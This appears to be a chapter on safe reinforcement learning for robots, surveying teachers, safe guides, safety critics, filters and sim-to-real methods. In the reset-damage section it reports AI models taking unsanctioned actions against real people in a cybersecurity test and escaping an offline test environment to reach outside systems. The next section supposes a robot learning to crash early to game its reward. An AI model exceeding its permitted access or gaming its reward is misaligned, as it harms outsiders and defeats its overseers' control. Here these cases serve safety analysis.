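Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with some dangerous water. The student moved in the direction it chose 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. The teacher's two soft interventions moved the student back one step when it came within one or two tiles of the water, and its hard intervention sent the student back to the start from one tile away. The teacher tried different sequences of interventions on 30 students, adjusting its plan according to how well they did. The researchers then used the best plan to train new students. The table shows results averaged over three runs of the whole procedure.

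| Training | Failures during training, per student | Success rate without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3,076 | 77% |
| Soft intervention, one tile from water | 0 | 85% |
| Soft intervention, two tiles from water | 0 | 83% |
| Hard intervention | 0 | 0% |
| Best plan, soft first and then hard | 0 | 96% |

The hard intervention kept students so close to the start that they never found the goal. The soft ones let them find it, but then progress stalled because students lost only one step when they made a mistake. The best plan used a soft intervention until the students could reach the goal and then switched to the hard one, which was more like the unsupervised lake.

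Turchetta and colleagues also trained students to land a simulated spacecraft on rough ground that it could not sense. The interventions did not prevent every crash. Students with the best plan failed 1.7 times on average during training, compared with 1,251 times for students without a teacher, and both groups eventually landed successfully on almost nine attempts in ten. Developing the plan took 140 earlier students, but the plan also worked for students with noisier sensors. They suggest that designers could develop a plan in a simulator and then use it to train physical robots.

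The spacecraft results are less impressive as a source of safe starting policies. In one set of tests, students trained under the best plan still failed on 10.5 per cent of their landings. A teacher can therefore make training far less destructive and still produce a policy too dangerous to use. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) also criticises the method for solving a less general problem than the usual form of safe reinforcement learning. The paper proposes adjusting the learner's safety budget during training instead of preparing a teacher in advance.

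*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes Robot-Trains-Robot, a system in which a robotic teacher resets a humanoid robot, provides rewards and physically supports it for safety while it learns.

### Damage that a reset leaves behind

Picking up a fallen robot doesn't undo any damage from the fall. If each fall has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a part, 200 falls have an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one break. Smaller changes matter too, because a robot with a bent wheel or a loose joint responds differently to the same commands, so what it learned earlier may no longer be true. Telrandhe and Sharma had to refit a joint in their robot arm's wrist after only two of their five sessions, even though their policies already worked most of the time.

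Resetting a software agent doesn't undo its effects outside the laboratory. If an agent in training emails a stranger, reloading the saved copy of its computer will not bring the email back. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) that AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, though no real-world harm resulted. According to the report, internet access was deliberately switched on for this test, which was neither a training run nor an escape from isolation. A test environment can also be connected to outside systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems from a test environment that was meant to be offline. The argument for tolerating failures holds only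 if the barrier between the laboratory and the outside world works however the learner behaves, since an untrained learner may try anything.

Even when resets work perfectly, the learner may come to depend on them. The students on the frozen lake did better with a hard intervention at the end because mistakes had too little consequence under the soft ones. A delivery robot might even learn to crash early. If it loses a point for every second on the road and a crash stops the deductions, then on a long route it can score higher by crashing early than by arriving. To prevent this, the penalty for a crash has to outweigh the points saved, or the limit on crashes has to be strict enough.

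A robot that keeps driving after a crash needs the opposite correction. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast driving, points out that a learner that ignores recovery time will overestimate the value of being in a collision. Its algorithm counts the actual recovery time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, rewards after a 100-step recovery count for 37 per cent of their value.

Resets also narrow the range of situations a learner sees, because every attempt begins in much the same place. Sharma and colleagues tested policies for moving a mug around a table from random starting positions. Performance fell by 37.4 per cent for the policy trained with frequent resets, and by 2 and 14.3 per cent for two policies trained with few resets. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when objects overlapped in ways the models had not seen in training. When the arm returned to its home position between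 tasks, one model succeeded 64 per cent of the time if it had been trained with a reset every four tasks, and 55 per cent if it had been reset every task.

Frequent resets make learning easier but can make the resulting policy more fragile. One compromise is to start with many resets and gradually reduce them. When Wu and colleagues reset the scene every four tasks early in training and every 32 tasks later on, one model succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when resets were rare from the start.

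A laboratory that ends every episode at the first collision also prevents the robot from practising what to do next, such as stopping, staying clear of the person it has hit and calling for help. The robot's designers can let some episodes continue after a failure, with a dummy lying on the ground, and add a penalty for further contact.

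## Training a safe policy before the task is known

When a company trains a robot, it may not know every job the robot will do. A delivery robot might carry parcels this year and groceries or hospital samples next year, each with its own reward. The people, kerbs and cyclists it has to avoid will be much the same, so the company could first teach the robot to avoid them, using only the cost signal, and add the task later.

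Yang and colleagues propose training one safe policy, the *guide*, before the tasks are known and reusing it for many of them. Researchers call such training *reward-free* because the learner gets no reward from the eventual task. Reusing a guide could prevent a lot of damage in the laboratory. If a robot needs 3,000 collisions with dummies to learn to avoid people, training separate policies for ten tasks takes 30,000 collisions, while training one guide takes 3,000.

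The guide cannot do any of these tasks itself because it has no input for the customer's address. A second policy, the *student*, has to learn the task in the real world, with the guide to keep it safe. Yang and colleagues call their method SaGui, short for Safe Guide.

### Giving the guide a reason to move

A robot trained only to be safe may learn to stand still, which gives the student no useful data. One remedy is to reward the guide for choosing its actions as randomly as the safety constraint allows. But a robot that turns left and right at random may spend the whole episode within the same square metre.

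SaGui therefore adds a bonus for moving to a different state:

$$r^{\text{guide}}_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(f(s_t),f(s_{t+1})\big)\big].$$

Here f picks out the relevant features of a state, such as the robot's position, and δ is the distance between two sets of features. In the experiments, the bonus was how far the robot moved at each step. The guide learns to maximize this bonus, plus a smaller one for randomness, while keeping its expected cost within the budget. The training algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, violates this limit early in training, which is acceptable in the laboratory.

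The bonus does not directly reward reaching new places, so a robot that circles an empty car park could earn as much as one that explores the town. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they found that combining larger movements with random actions greatly improved exploration in practice. A guide trained only for randomness was also safe, but it covered a smaller area.

### Teaching the student to imitate the guide

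The student receives the guide's safety-related inputs as well as information about the goal. It earns the task's reward plus a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to take:

$$r_t+\beta\,\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The weight β is the Lagrangian multiplier for cost, so it rises while the student's cost is over budget and falls once the cost is under budget. Training therefore pushes the student strongly to copy the guide until it is safe, then lets it focus on the task.

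Suppose the student is approaching a pedestrian, and the guide would brake with probability 0.8 and accelerate with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.2 and −4.6. If β is 2, the student's penalty for accelerating is almost nine points larger than for braking, which probably outweighs any time saved. If β has fallen to 0.05, the difference is only about 0.2 points.

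This bonus alone does not make the first episodes safe, because an untrained student has not yet learned to imitate anyone. SaGui also needs a rule for when the guide controls the robot. Yang and colleagues tested two:

- With *linear-decay*, the guide has control at the start of training, and its probability of being in control then falls by a fixed amount after each round of learning.
- With *control-switch*, the student starts every episode. After the first unsafe event, the guide takes over until the episode ends.

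Control-switch lets the student collect more data from its own actions, and it doesn't need a schedule. If the student becomes safe quickly, the guide rarely takes over.

Learning from the guide's actions can destabilize the student's estimates, because the guide may behave very differently from the student. SaGui therefore weights each recorded step by the student's probability of taking that action, divided by the probability that the policy that took it had assigned to it. If the guide braked with probability 0.8 and the student would have braked with probability 0.2, the step gets a weight of 0.25. The algorithm keeps all weights between 0.1 and 2 so that a few unusual steps cannot dominate.

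### Why control-switch can be safe from the first episode

In the experiments, each unsafe step used one unit of the safety budget. Under control-switch, the student can cause only one unsafe step per episode before it loses control. With a budget of five, even an untrained student leaves four for the guide. The combination stays within budget if the guide causes at most four more unsafe steps on average, starting from wherever the student lost control.

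This calculation ignores discounting. If the student has driven into the middle of a dangerous area, the guide may also need several costly steps to get out. Yang and colleagues therefore train the guide to keep its expected cost within the budget even when it starts from an unsafe situation.

By the same calculation, the rule would fail if the budget were 0.01 collisions per delivery and an untrained student hit someone on most deliveries, because the robot would be far over budget before the guide acted. Control-switch suits tasks where a few unsafe steps are tolerable, such as driving briefly over a flower bed. For rare and serious harms, the guide would have to take over earlier.

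### The Safety Gym experiments

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three simulated settings built with Safety Gym. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous areas and fragile objects (*vases*). It could sense only where things were relative to itself. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

| Setting | Robot | Obstacles | What moved between episodes | Safety budget | Training steps, approximately |
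|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Only the robot's start | 5 | 1.25 million |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The start and the goal | 8 | 2.5 million |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Everything | 25 | 4 million |

Yang and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times in each setting and compared the two versions of SaGui with five alternatives. Four were versions of CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, each tested both learning from scratch and after *pre-training*, in which the algorithm learned to move around safely using the guide's bonus before starting the real task. The fifth was Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), in which an expert policy demonstrates the task and takes over when the student acts unsafely. Because the expert had already learned the target task, they treat EGPO as an upper bound rather than a fair competitor.

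Only EGPO and SaGui with control-switch stayed within the budget throughout training in all three settings. The other algorithms' violations could be serious. The scales on the plots of average cost run to about 300 per episode in the static setting, where the budget was 5, and to about 80 in the other two.

SaGui with linear-decay did not keep the robot safe in the semi-dynamic and dynamic settings. Yang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to having too little data from the student early in training. The method also transfers control to the student on a fixed schedule, whether or not the student is ready.

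EGPO earned high rewards from the start because its expert could already do the task. SaGui with control-switch soon found policies that performed about as well, even though its guide had never encountered a goal. SaGui with control-switch was the only method whose student became safe and successful on its own in every setting. EGPO's student did not learn a safe policy, so it might still have needed the expert after training.

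### Why pre-training was not enough

The pre-trained policies had advantages over SaGui's guide, since they had learned to limit cost and their inputs already included the goal's position. Yet pre-training did not make CPO or SAC-Lagrangian safer while they learned the target task, and it sometimes made their final policies worse. The main exception was CPO in the static setting, where the final policy improved considerably.

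Yang and colleagues suspect that the learners struggled to adapt to a new reward. SAC-Lagrangian's problem was especially clear because it also kept its old estimates of future reward. A robot that has learned to value covering as much ground as possible must unlearn this when its task is to reach one particular place. Meanwhile, each update changes its policy, and nothing restores the earlier policy when the new one becomes dangerous.

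The comparison does not rule out a pre-trained policy as a useful starting point, because none of the alternatives combined one with a guide that could take over. Wendl and colleagues report that their algorithm SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy trained under different dynamics, met the constraints throughout learning in every task of that experiment. The problem seems to be training a safe policy further without anything to keep it safe.

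Further tests in the static setting isolated the effects of SaGui's components. When the student had sole control during training, it learned a safe policy by imitating the guide but broke the limit early in training. Giving the guide sole control kept the robot safe, but the student did not learn the best safe policy. Keeping the imitation weight fixed, or reducing it on a schedule, slowed learning without affecting safety. A guide trained without the movement bonus also kept the robot safe, but the student needed more steps to perform well.

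So the takeover rule made the early episodes safe, while the imitation bonus and the guide that explored more mainly sped up learning. A company that already has a safe controller that explores little could therefore try using it as a guide.

### What the experiments leave out

Yang and colleagues do not count the steps or violations from training the guide. They argue that these become negligible per task if enough tasks use the same guide. Two million laboratory steps, for example, would add only 40,000 to each of fifty tasks. The experiments used each guide for one type of task, navigation to a goal, so they do not test whether one guide helps with many different tasks.

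They measure safety by average cost per episode, which can hide a few very unsafe episodes. Averaging over ten runs can also hide one run that was much less safe than the others.

The students' progress would be hard to measure outside a simulator. After each round of training, Yang and colleagues ran the student alone for 100 test episodes, which would be dangerous in the real world early in training. A company could instead track how often the guide has to take over, but that does not show how badly the student would have behaved without the guide.

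These experiments also used the same simulator for the laboratory and the "real world", adding a goal only in the latter. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide has the same expected cost in the target task as in the laboratory if everything relevant to safety works the same way in both, a condition the experiments met by design.

### Taking over before a crash

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to changing lanes on a simulated motorway, and addresses the problem of a guide that waits for an unsafe event. Qisong Yang, the first author of the SaGui paper, is a co-author. The *teacher* in this method has the same role as SaGui's guide. It learns in a simpler driving environment, with a bonus for moving and no reward for the target task.

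The cost in this method is a warning of danger. It starts to rise when the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds of travel. At 20 metres per second, that is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25 and one of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode, which gives it a chance to prevent a collision.

The threshold rises when the teacher has been intervening on less than a chosen share of steps, such as 5 per cent, which gives the student more freedom. It falls when the teacher has been intervening more often than that, so the teacher steps in sooner. As in SaGui, the student also receives a bonus for actions the teacher would take, with more weight when costs are too high.

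Huang and colleagues compared the resulting student with several alternatives, including a *fine-tuned* policy, which started as a copy of the teacher and kept training on the target task. The results below are for medium traffic.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |
| Untrained student | 16.3 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 |
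| Lagrangian method from scratch (PPO) | 42.5 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 44.6 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.5 |
| Student trained with the teacher | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |

Fine-tuning made the teacher faster and much better at the task, but more than tripled its safety cost. This supports Yang and colleagues' finding about pre-training, but the fine-tuned policy still crashed less often than the one trained from scratch, so its earlier training had some lasting benefit.

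The trained student did better than its teacher on reward and cost. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the simulated traffic with recorded movements of real vehicles, the student crashed in 9 per cent of episodes and the fine-tuned policy in 10 per cent. The recorded vehicles could not brake or swerve to avoid a collision, which may explain some of these crashes.

With teacher takeover alone, using a fixed rule and without the imitation bonus or the reweighting of the teacher's data, the final policy still crashed in 34 to 39 per cent of episodes, depending on the traffic. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their method guarantees safety. Their theorem limits how far the combined policy's reward can differ from the teacher's, but it does not directly limit crashes.

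### Carrying over an estimate of danger

A robot can also carry over what it learned about danger in the laboratory as a risk estimate. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the probability of failure after a given action in a given state. Their method, SQRL, uses the critic to block risky actions while the robot learns a new task. Unlike SaGui, SQRL first trains on an easier version of the task and carries over the resulting policy along with the critic.

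The critic learns from the rule

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where I(s) is one if the state is a failure and zero otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount γ makes distant failures count for less. Srinivasan and colleagues' default settings were a discount of 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1. An action certain to cause a failure six steps later scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the critic blocks it. If the failure is seven steps away, the score is about 0.08 and the action passes. The method then relies on the robot still having a safe action a step later.

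The critic's estimates also depend on how the robot will behave afterwards. Driving slowly past a pedestrian is safe if the robot continues carefully, but not if it then steers at random. A critic trained on all the data from an untrained policy would therefore rate almost every action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training the critic on episodes in which it already blocks risky actions. In these episodes, the robot tends to choose actions just below the risk threshold, because they reveal the most about where the boundary lies.

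On the new task, the policy proposes several actions and the critic removes those above the threshold. If none are left, the robot takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments:

- A simulated spider had to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between lava pits or by a longer route around them. It fell in only 1 per cent of the time while learning.
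- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, compared with roughly three times as often for a pre-trained policy without a critic.
- A robot hand had to turn a cube further than in its earlier training. It dropped the cube less often than the alternatives, but the policy without a critic became better at the task.

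The walking robot's pre-trained policy also needed something more to remain safe. The cube result shows a drawback of relying on a critic that may overestimate the risk of unfamiliar movements.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy used on the new task stays below the risk threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exactly right, its training data must cover every state and action the robot will encounter, and every safe state must offer a way to stay safe. Any action that could lead straight to a failure must also do so with a probability above the threshold. They make these assumptions only for the proof, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

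The assumption about coverage is especially problematic before the task is known. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic trained only on a safety policy's own actions mostly learns how well that policy can avoid failure. If the policy stays safe by never grasping a bag, the critic gets no data about dragging the bag across a table, yet it has to judge that action when a task policy proposes it.

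One way to fill the gap is to collect data from ordinary tasks too. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses 25 combinations of task and robot body. It gathers its first data with the normal task controllers, then runs later episodes with an 80 per cent chance of the safety filter being on. But to choose these tasks, designers must guess what the robot will have to do. A guide with a bonus for movement collects more varied data than one that stands still, but driving around a yard won't teach it what happens when it lifts a heavy parcel.

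### Warning the learner without blocking it

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) object that filtering actions by a single danger score can make a learner too cautious. A bad experience early in training may lead it to overestimate the risk everywhere and stop exploring. In a small island world, for example, their standard learner avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three squares, and did not consistently reach the goal.

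The method gives the learner more detailed information and lets it decide what to do. A *steps-to-cost* model estimates the probability that the next unsafe state is one step away, two steps away and so on, up to a fixed horizon. The policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. A delivery robot could then distinguish a cyclist it will probably hit at the next step from one who may become a danger in ten steps.

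The model learns by counting backwards from each unsafe event in the robot's experience. It uses data from many earlier policies, so it depends less on the latest one. To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the model on a Safety Gym task with buttons, fixed its parameters and used it in a task that required reaching a goal. They report that the safety information transferred well.

This approach may help a robot explore, but it does not provide a safe first policy. An untrained policy has not learned what the warnings mean and can still drive into the cyclist, so it would also need a guide or a filter, at least at first.

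### Carrying over a policy that only protects

In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) separate safety from the task even when the task is already known. In the laboratory, they train a *task policy* to make a robot walk quickly and a *protective policy* to keep it from falling. The protective policy receives a constant reward for staying upright, which is reduced if it works against the task, for instance by walking backwards.

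A third network, the *safety estimator*, determines which policy controls the robot. It predicts how well the protective policy would do if it took over after one more action by the task policy. The extra action matters because a robot that could stop safely now might fall if it took another fast step first.

The robot starts in its new environment using only the protective policy. It then gives the task policy more control in each trial until the robot falls. Next, it goes back one setting and adjusts how soon the task policy can resume control after a rescue, until the robot falls again. The procedure therefore causes at most two unsafe trials.

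Yu and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. They moved three to a different physics simulator with delayed signals. They moved the fourth, a four-legged robot, from flat ground to steps and weakened its motors. The table compares their method with a task policy trained under varied conditions and with a search that could use up to 20 trials to find the best settings.

| Robot | Varied training only | Protective transfer | Longer search | Failed trials in longer search |
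|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 402 | 1,701 | 2,093 | 7.0 |
| Cheetah | 290 | 1,402 | 1,537 | 9.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,000 | 1,656 | 1,947 | 9.3 |
| Four-legged robot | 475 | 1,282 | 1,616 | 10.3 |

Protective transfer performed much better than varied training alone. The longer search found even better settings, but it had seven to ten failed trials instead of at most two.

The paper also gives some direct evidence that safe behaviour can transfer better than skill at a task. In the new environments, the protective policy kept the hopper safe for an average of 75 per cent of the maximum episode length, compared with 15 per cent for the task policy. The figures were 100 and 30 per cent for the cheetah, and 97 and 17 per cent for the two-legged walker.

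Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because standing upright depends less on the exact dynamics than running does. They caution that this may not hold for other problems. A delivery robot halfway across a road, for instance, has to find a gap and leave the road, which depends on how traffic behaves. Even for the hopper, a policy trained only to stay safe often failed to last a full episode.

### Keeping the protection on

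*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first trains a critic that estimates danger and a protective fallback policy, then trains policies for particular tasks with both in place as a filter. At each step, the filter accepts the proposed action if the critic rates it as safe. Otherwise it searches for a similar action that passes, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. Because these corrections occur during training, the task policy can learn strategies that avoid them.

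*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a filter need not permanently limit the learner's performance. A policy trained behind a suitable filter eventually performs as well as one trained to account for the safety limits, and the task policy needs no special information about the filter. But the result assumes that the filter never lets the agent leave the safe set, which a critic learned from limited data cannot ensure.

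Both methods keep the same filter on after training, whereas SaGui's student is meant to act without its guide. A permanent filter can catch mistakes that the student would make alone. But the company then has to keep the critic and fallback policy up to date for as long as it uses the robot, including when it gives the robot a task that nobody had in mind when those components were trained.

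## Whether a policy safe in the laboratory is safe in the real world

A robot that has learned to avoid people in a fenced yard may still hit them in the street if the street differs from the yard in a way that affects safety. Researchers use the term *sim-to-real gap* for the difference between how a laboratory and the real world respond to the same action. The term comes from simulators, but a fenced yard has this gap too.

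### When safety carries over exactly

Yang and colleagues, who train a safe guide before the task is known, prove that any policy that is safe in the laboratory is also safe in the real world under three conditions:

- The robot has the same actions in both.
- The laboratory's safety budget is no larger than the real one.
- The laboratory keeps every feature of the real world that affects cost.

The condition about features is similar to the rule for merging states in AlwaysSafe. Each real state s corresponds to a laboratory state Ξ(s), which may leave out some details. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following some policy π. If two real states look the same in the laboratory, this cost must be the same in both, for every action and every policy:

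$$\Xi(s)=\Xi(s')\ \Rightarrow\ Q_{\pi}(s,a)=Q_{\pi}(s',a).$$

The proof uses a hypothetical robot that takes its first T steps in the laboratory and then continues in the real world. When T is zero, the whole episode takes place in the real world. Each extra laboratory step replaces a real state with an average over all the real states that look like it. These states all have the same expected cost, so averaging over them leaves the total unchanged, however large T is. The policy therefore has the same expected cost in the laboratory as in the real world, and if it stays within the laboratory's budget, it also stays within the real-world budget.

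Suppose the yard is always dry but the street is icy one day in ten, and the robot can't sense ice. If braking late near a pedestrian has an expected cost of 0.01 on dry ground and 0.3 on ice, the guide's average cost for this manoeuvre is 0.01 in the yard and 0.039 in the street. The condition fails because dry and icy ground look identical to the robot.

The theorem also assumes that the laboratory is a correct simplification of the real world. Yang and colleagues define the laboratory's costs and transition probabilities as weighted averages of the real ones, but engineers build real simulators from measurements and guesses. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and it gives no estimate of how much the cost might rise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory may offer no useful safety information if the costs or the situations change, and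 they recommend other methods in such cases.

### A laboratory without people

A robot can be trained in an isolated area where its failures are acceptable. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that if the robot is meant to work around people, such an area would probably contain none of the people the robot has to learn about, so it would not represent the place where the robot will work. They also expect simulators to differ from reality, however carefully engineers build them.

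Their remedy is to limit the harm a robot can do while it adapts. The robot starts with a low limit on *torque*, the turning force of its motors, and may use more only after behaving safely in its new surroundings. The rule is

$$p_u\,T_{\lim}\le D_{\text{safe}},$$

where p_u is the share of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety rule, T_lim is the torque limit and D_safe is the expected damage that its designers will accept. If D_safe is 0.5, a robot that breaks the rule all the time may use 0.5 newton metres, and one that breaks it on a quarter of its steps may use 2.

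The robot keeps learning, so its next policy could be less safe than the one just measured. Held and colleagues therefore add two allowances to the measured share of steps that break the rule before setting the new limit. One is the probability that the policy commands more torque than the current limit permits, since a higher limit would allow those actions. The other is the largest share of the policy's actions that the next update could change, which is about 0.13 with the settings they used for adaptation. If a robot breaks the rule on 20 per cent of its steps and commands too much torque on 10 per cent, the predicted share is about 0.43, and the new limit is 0.5/0.43, or about 1.2 newton metres.

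The method was tested on a robot arm that had to swirl a cup in a circle without tilting it too far. The arm was first trained in one simulator, then moved to another where the masses and damping were 10 to 100 times smaller. The torque limit started at 0.1 newton metres and could rise by at most 5 per cent per round of learning, so reaching the maximum of 3 would take at least 70 rounds, or about an hour of operation. The expected damage stayed below the damage limit throughout, whereas an arm that could use 3 newton metres from the start caused a lot of damage early on. Damage also exceeded the limit when either allowance was left out.

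They then moved the policy to a real robot and filled the cup with almonds. In about eight minutes of swirling, the robot spilled 7.8 almonds on average, compared with 18.2 for a robot without torque limits. In real-world tests of the damage limit, D_safe was 1.3, but friction in the arm was so high that they had to start at 1.8 newton metres. The first attempts were therefore within the limit only if the robot broke the rule on at most 72 per cent of its steps. Measured damage stayed below the limit in all three runs, but the method had not guaranteed this at the start.

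The approach depends on the assumption that a weaker robot does less damage, which is reasonable for an arm holding a cup. A delivery robot could likewise limit its speed, which would make most collisions with pedestrians milder. But a slower robot also takes longer to cross a road, and a speed limit would not have helped the bus passengers in Tallinn, whose driver braked sharply for a robot on a crossing.

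### Training in many simulators at once

The most common way to prepare a robot for an imperfectly known world is *domain randomization*. Designers create many versions of a simulator, varying properties such as friction, mass and motor strength, and train one policy to work across all of them. They hope the real world will be close enough to some of these versions. They can also require the policy's expected cost, averaged over the simulators, to stay within a safety limit.

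A policy can keep this average within budget and still be unsafe in one of the simulators. If its cost is 3 in nine simulators and 20 in the tenth, the average is 4.7, which is within a budget of 5. If the real pavement resembles the tenth simulator, the robot's cost will be about four times the budget.

The simulators may also all be wrong in the same direction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be restated as a choice between two routes. Either route may end in a quiet street, where there is no reward or cost, or in a busy one, where every step earns one unit of reward and incurs one unit of cost. The table shows the results with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost budget of 5.4.

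| Route | Chance of the busy street in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Training selects route A because it earns more and appears just within the budget. In reality, only route B is safe. A proof by As and colleagues shows that this can happen with any nonzero error in the simulators, however small.

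Making the simulators more varied does not always help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle setting fourfold, but policies trained with domain randomization still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator.

### How much a simulator's errors can cost

As and colleagues derive a limit on the real cost of a policy π from its cost in simulation:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_{\xi}(s,a)\big].$$

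The first term on the right is the average cost over the simulators, each identified by its settings ξ. The second is a penalty for the simulators' errors. D is the distance between the next states a simulator predicts and the real ones, after matching them as closely as possible. The formula averages D over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

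An error of size D on one step puts the robot in a slightly different state than predicted, which can change its future cost by up to L times D. Similar errors can occur on every step, and the factor γ/(1 − γ) adds them up, with later ones counting for less.

Suppose L is 1, the average error is 0.1 and the budget is 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so any policy with a simulated cost of at most 4.1 is guaranteed to be safe in the real world. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9. This is almost twice the budget, so the formula cannot guarantee that any policy is safe, even one with no cost in simulation. To guarantee that a policy with no simulated cost is safe, the average error would have to be about 0.05 or less.

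A policy that fails this test may still be safe, because the formula gives only an upper limit. But a discount factor of 0.99 is common, and Yang and colleagues used it in their experiments. For tasks with many steps, a simulator has to be very accurate before we can use the formula to prove that a policy safe in simulation is also safe in the real world.

### Treating disagreement as danger

The formula suggests training safer policies by adding the possible error to the cost of each step, so that the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators could be badly wrong. As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a large enough penalty of this kind is safe in the real world. But nobody can calculate the errors without real-world data, and L is also unknown.

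Their algorithm, SPiDR, uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute:

1. The policy chooses an action in one simulator, which moves the robot to its next state.
2. The algorithm tries the same action from the same starting state in several other simulators with different settings.
3. It measures the variance of their predictions for each number that describes the state, and adds these variances up.
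4. It multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost of that step.
5. It uses these higher costs to train the policy with an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems.

Suppose half the simulators predict that a delivery robot will stop 0.2 metres from a kerb and half predict 0.8 metres. The variance is 0.09, so with λ at 10, braking this late adds a penalty of 0.9, even if no simulator recorded an accident. On a straight, empty path, the simulators' predictions are nearly identical, so the penalty is close to zero.

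A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget, but this requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulators are accurate. When As and colleagues tried this with a real race car, the car broke the limit even with a budget of zero in simulation, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict budget.

### What the guarantee assumes about the gap

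Simulators can agree with one another and still be wrong. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error of any simulator in a given state is at most

$$C_1\,v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n},$$

where v is the disagreement, n is the number of simulators compared and the C's are constants, apart from factors that grow slowly with n. The number ε limits how far the real world may be from the average of the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but has no effect on ε. The weight λ has to be large enough to cover this remaining error too, and no amount of simulation can tell the designers how large it is.

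ε is based on KL divergence, which is infinite if something that can happen in the real world is impossible in the simulators. So if no simulator includes a child running after a ball, the proof does not apply to streets where children play.

The proof also requires the expected cost to change gradually as the state changes. Near a lamp-post, though, a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the robot hits it, so L may be very large, and the penalty has to grow in proportion.

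### Tests on two real robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The table compares the costs with the budget for each.

| Robot | What counted as a cost | Real trials | Ordinary domain randomization | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | Hitting an obstacle, weighted by the energy of the impact, or leaving the arena | 5 | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality | Within budget in reality |
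| Go1 | Any joint entering the outer quarter of its range | 10 | Within budget in simulation, far over it in reality | Within budget in reality |

The safety of policies trained with domain randomization did not carry over to the real world. SPiDR's extra caution did not make the robots noticeably worse at their tasks. The race car did better with SPiDR, because the policy from domain randomization was so fast that it often overshot the target. The four-legged robot completed all its trials with SPiDR without falling, while with a competing method, RAMU, it followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU failed mainly because it was trained with a single set of simulator settings.

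SPiDR was also tested on six tasks in which policies were moved from one simulator to another. It stayed within the budget on all six, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded it every time. The race-car task is the most informative, because the training simulators all left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods that stayed within the budget. This suggests that disagreement between simulators can sometimes reveal where they are unreliable, even when they share the same flaw. A fast turn, for example, may be hard to predict with or without a model of the tyres.

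Having to choose λ somewhat weakens the claim of safety without real-world data. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value, testing the policy on the real robot and lowering λ until the real cost is close to the budget. The first test is safe only if the starting value is large enough, which the designers have to judge from their knowledge of the simulator. Each later test uses a less cautious policy and could exceed the budget. This risk is acceptable for a small race car, but a company might not want to tune λ by testing a delivery robot among pedestrians.

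### A realistic stage in the middle

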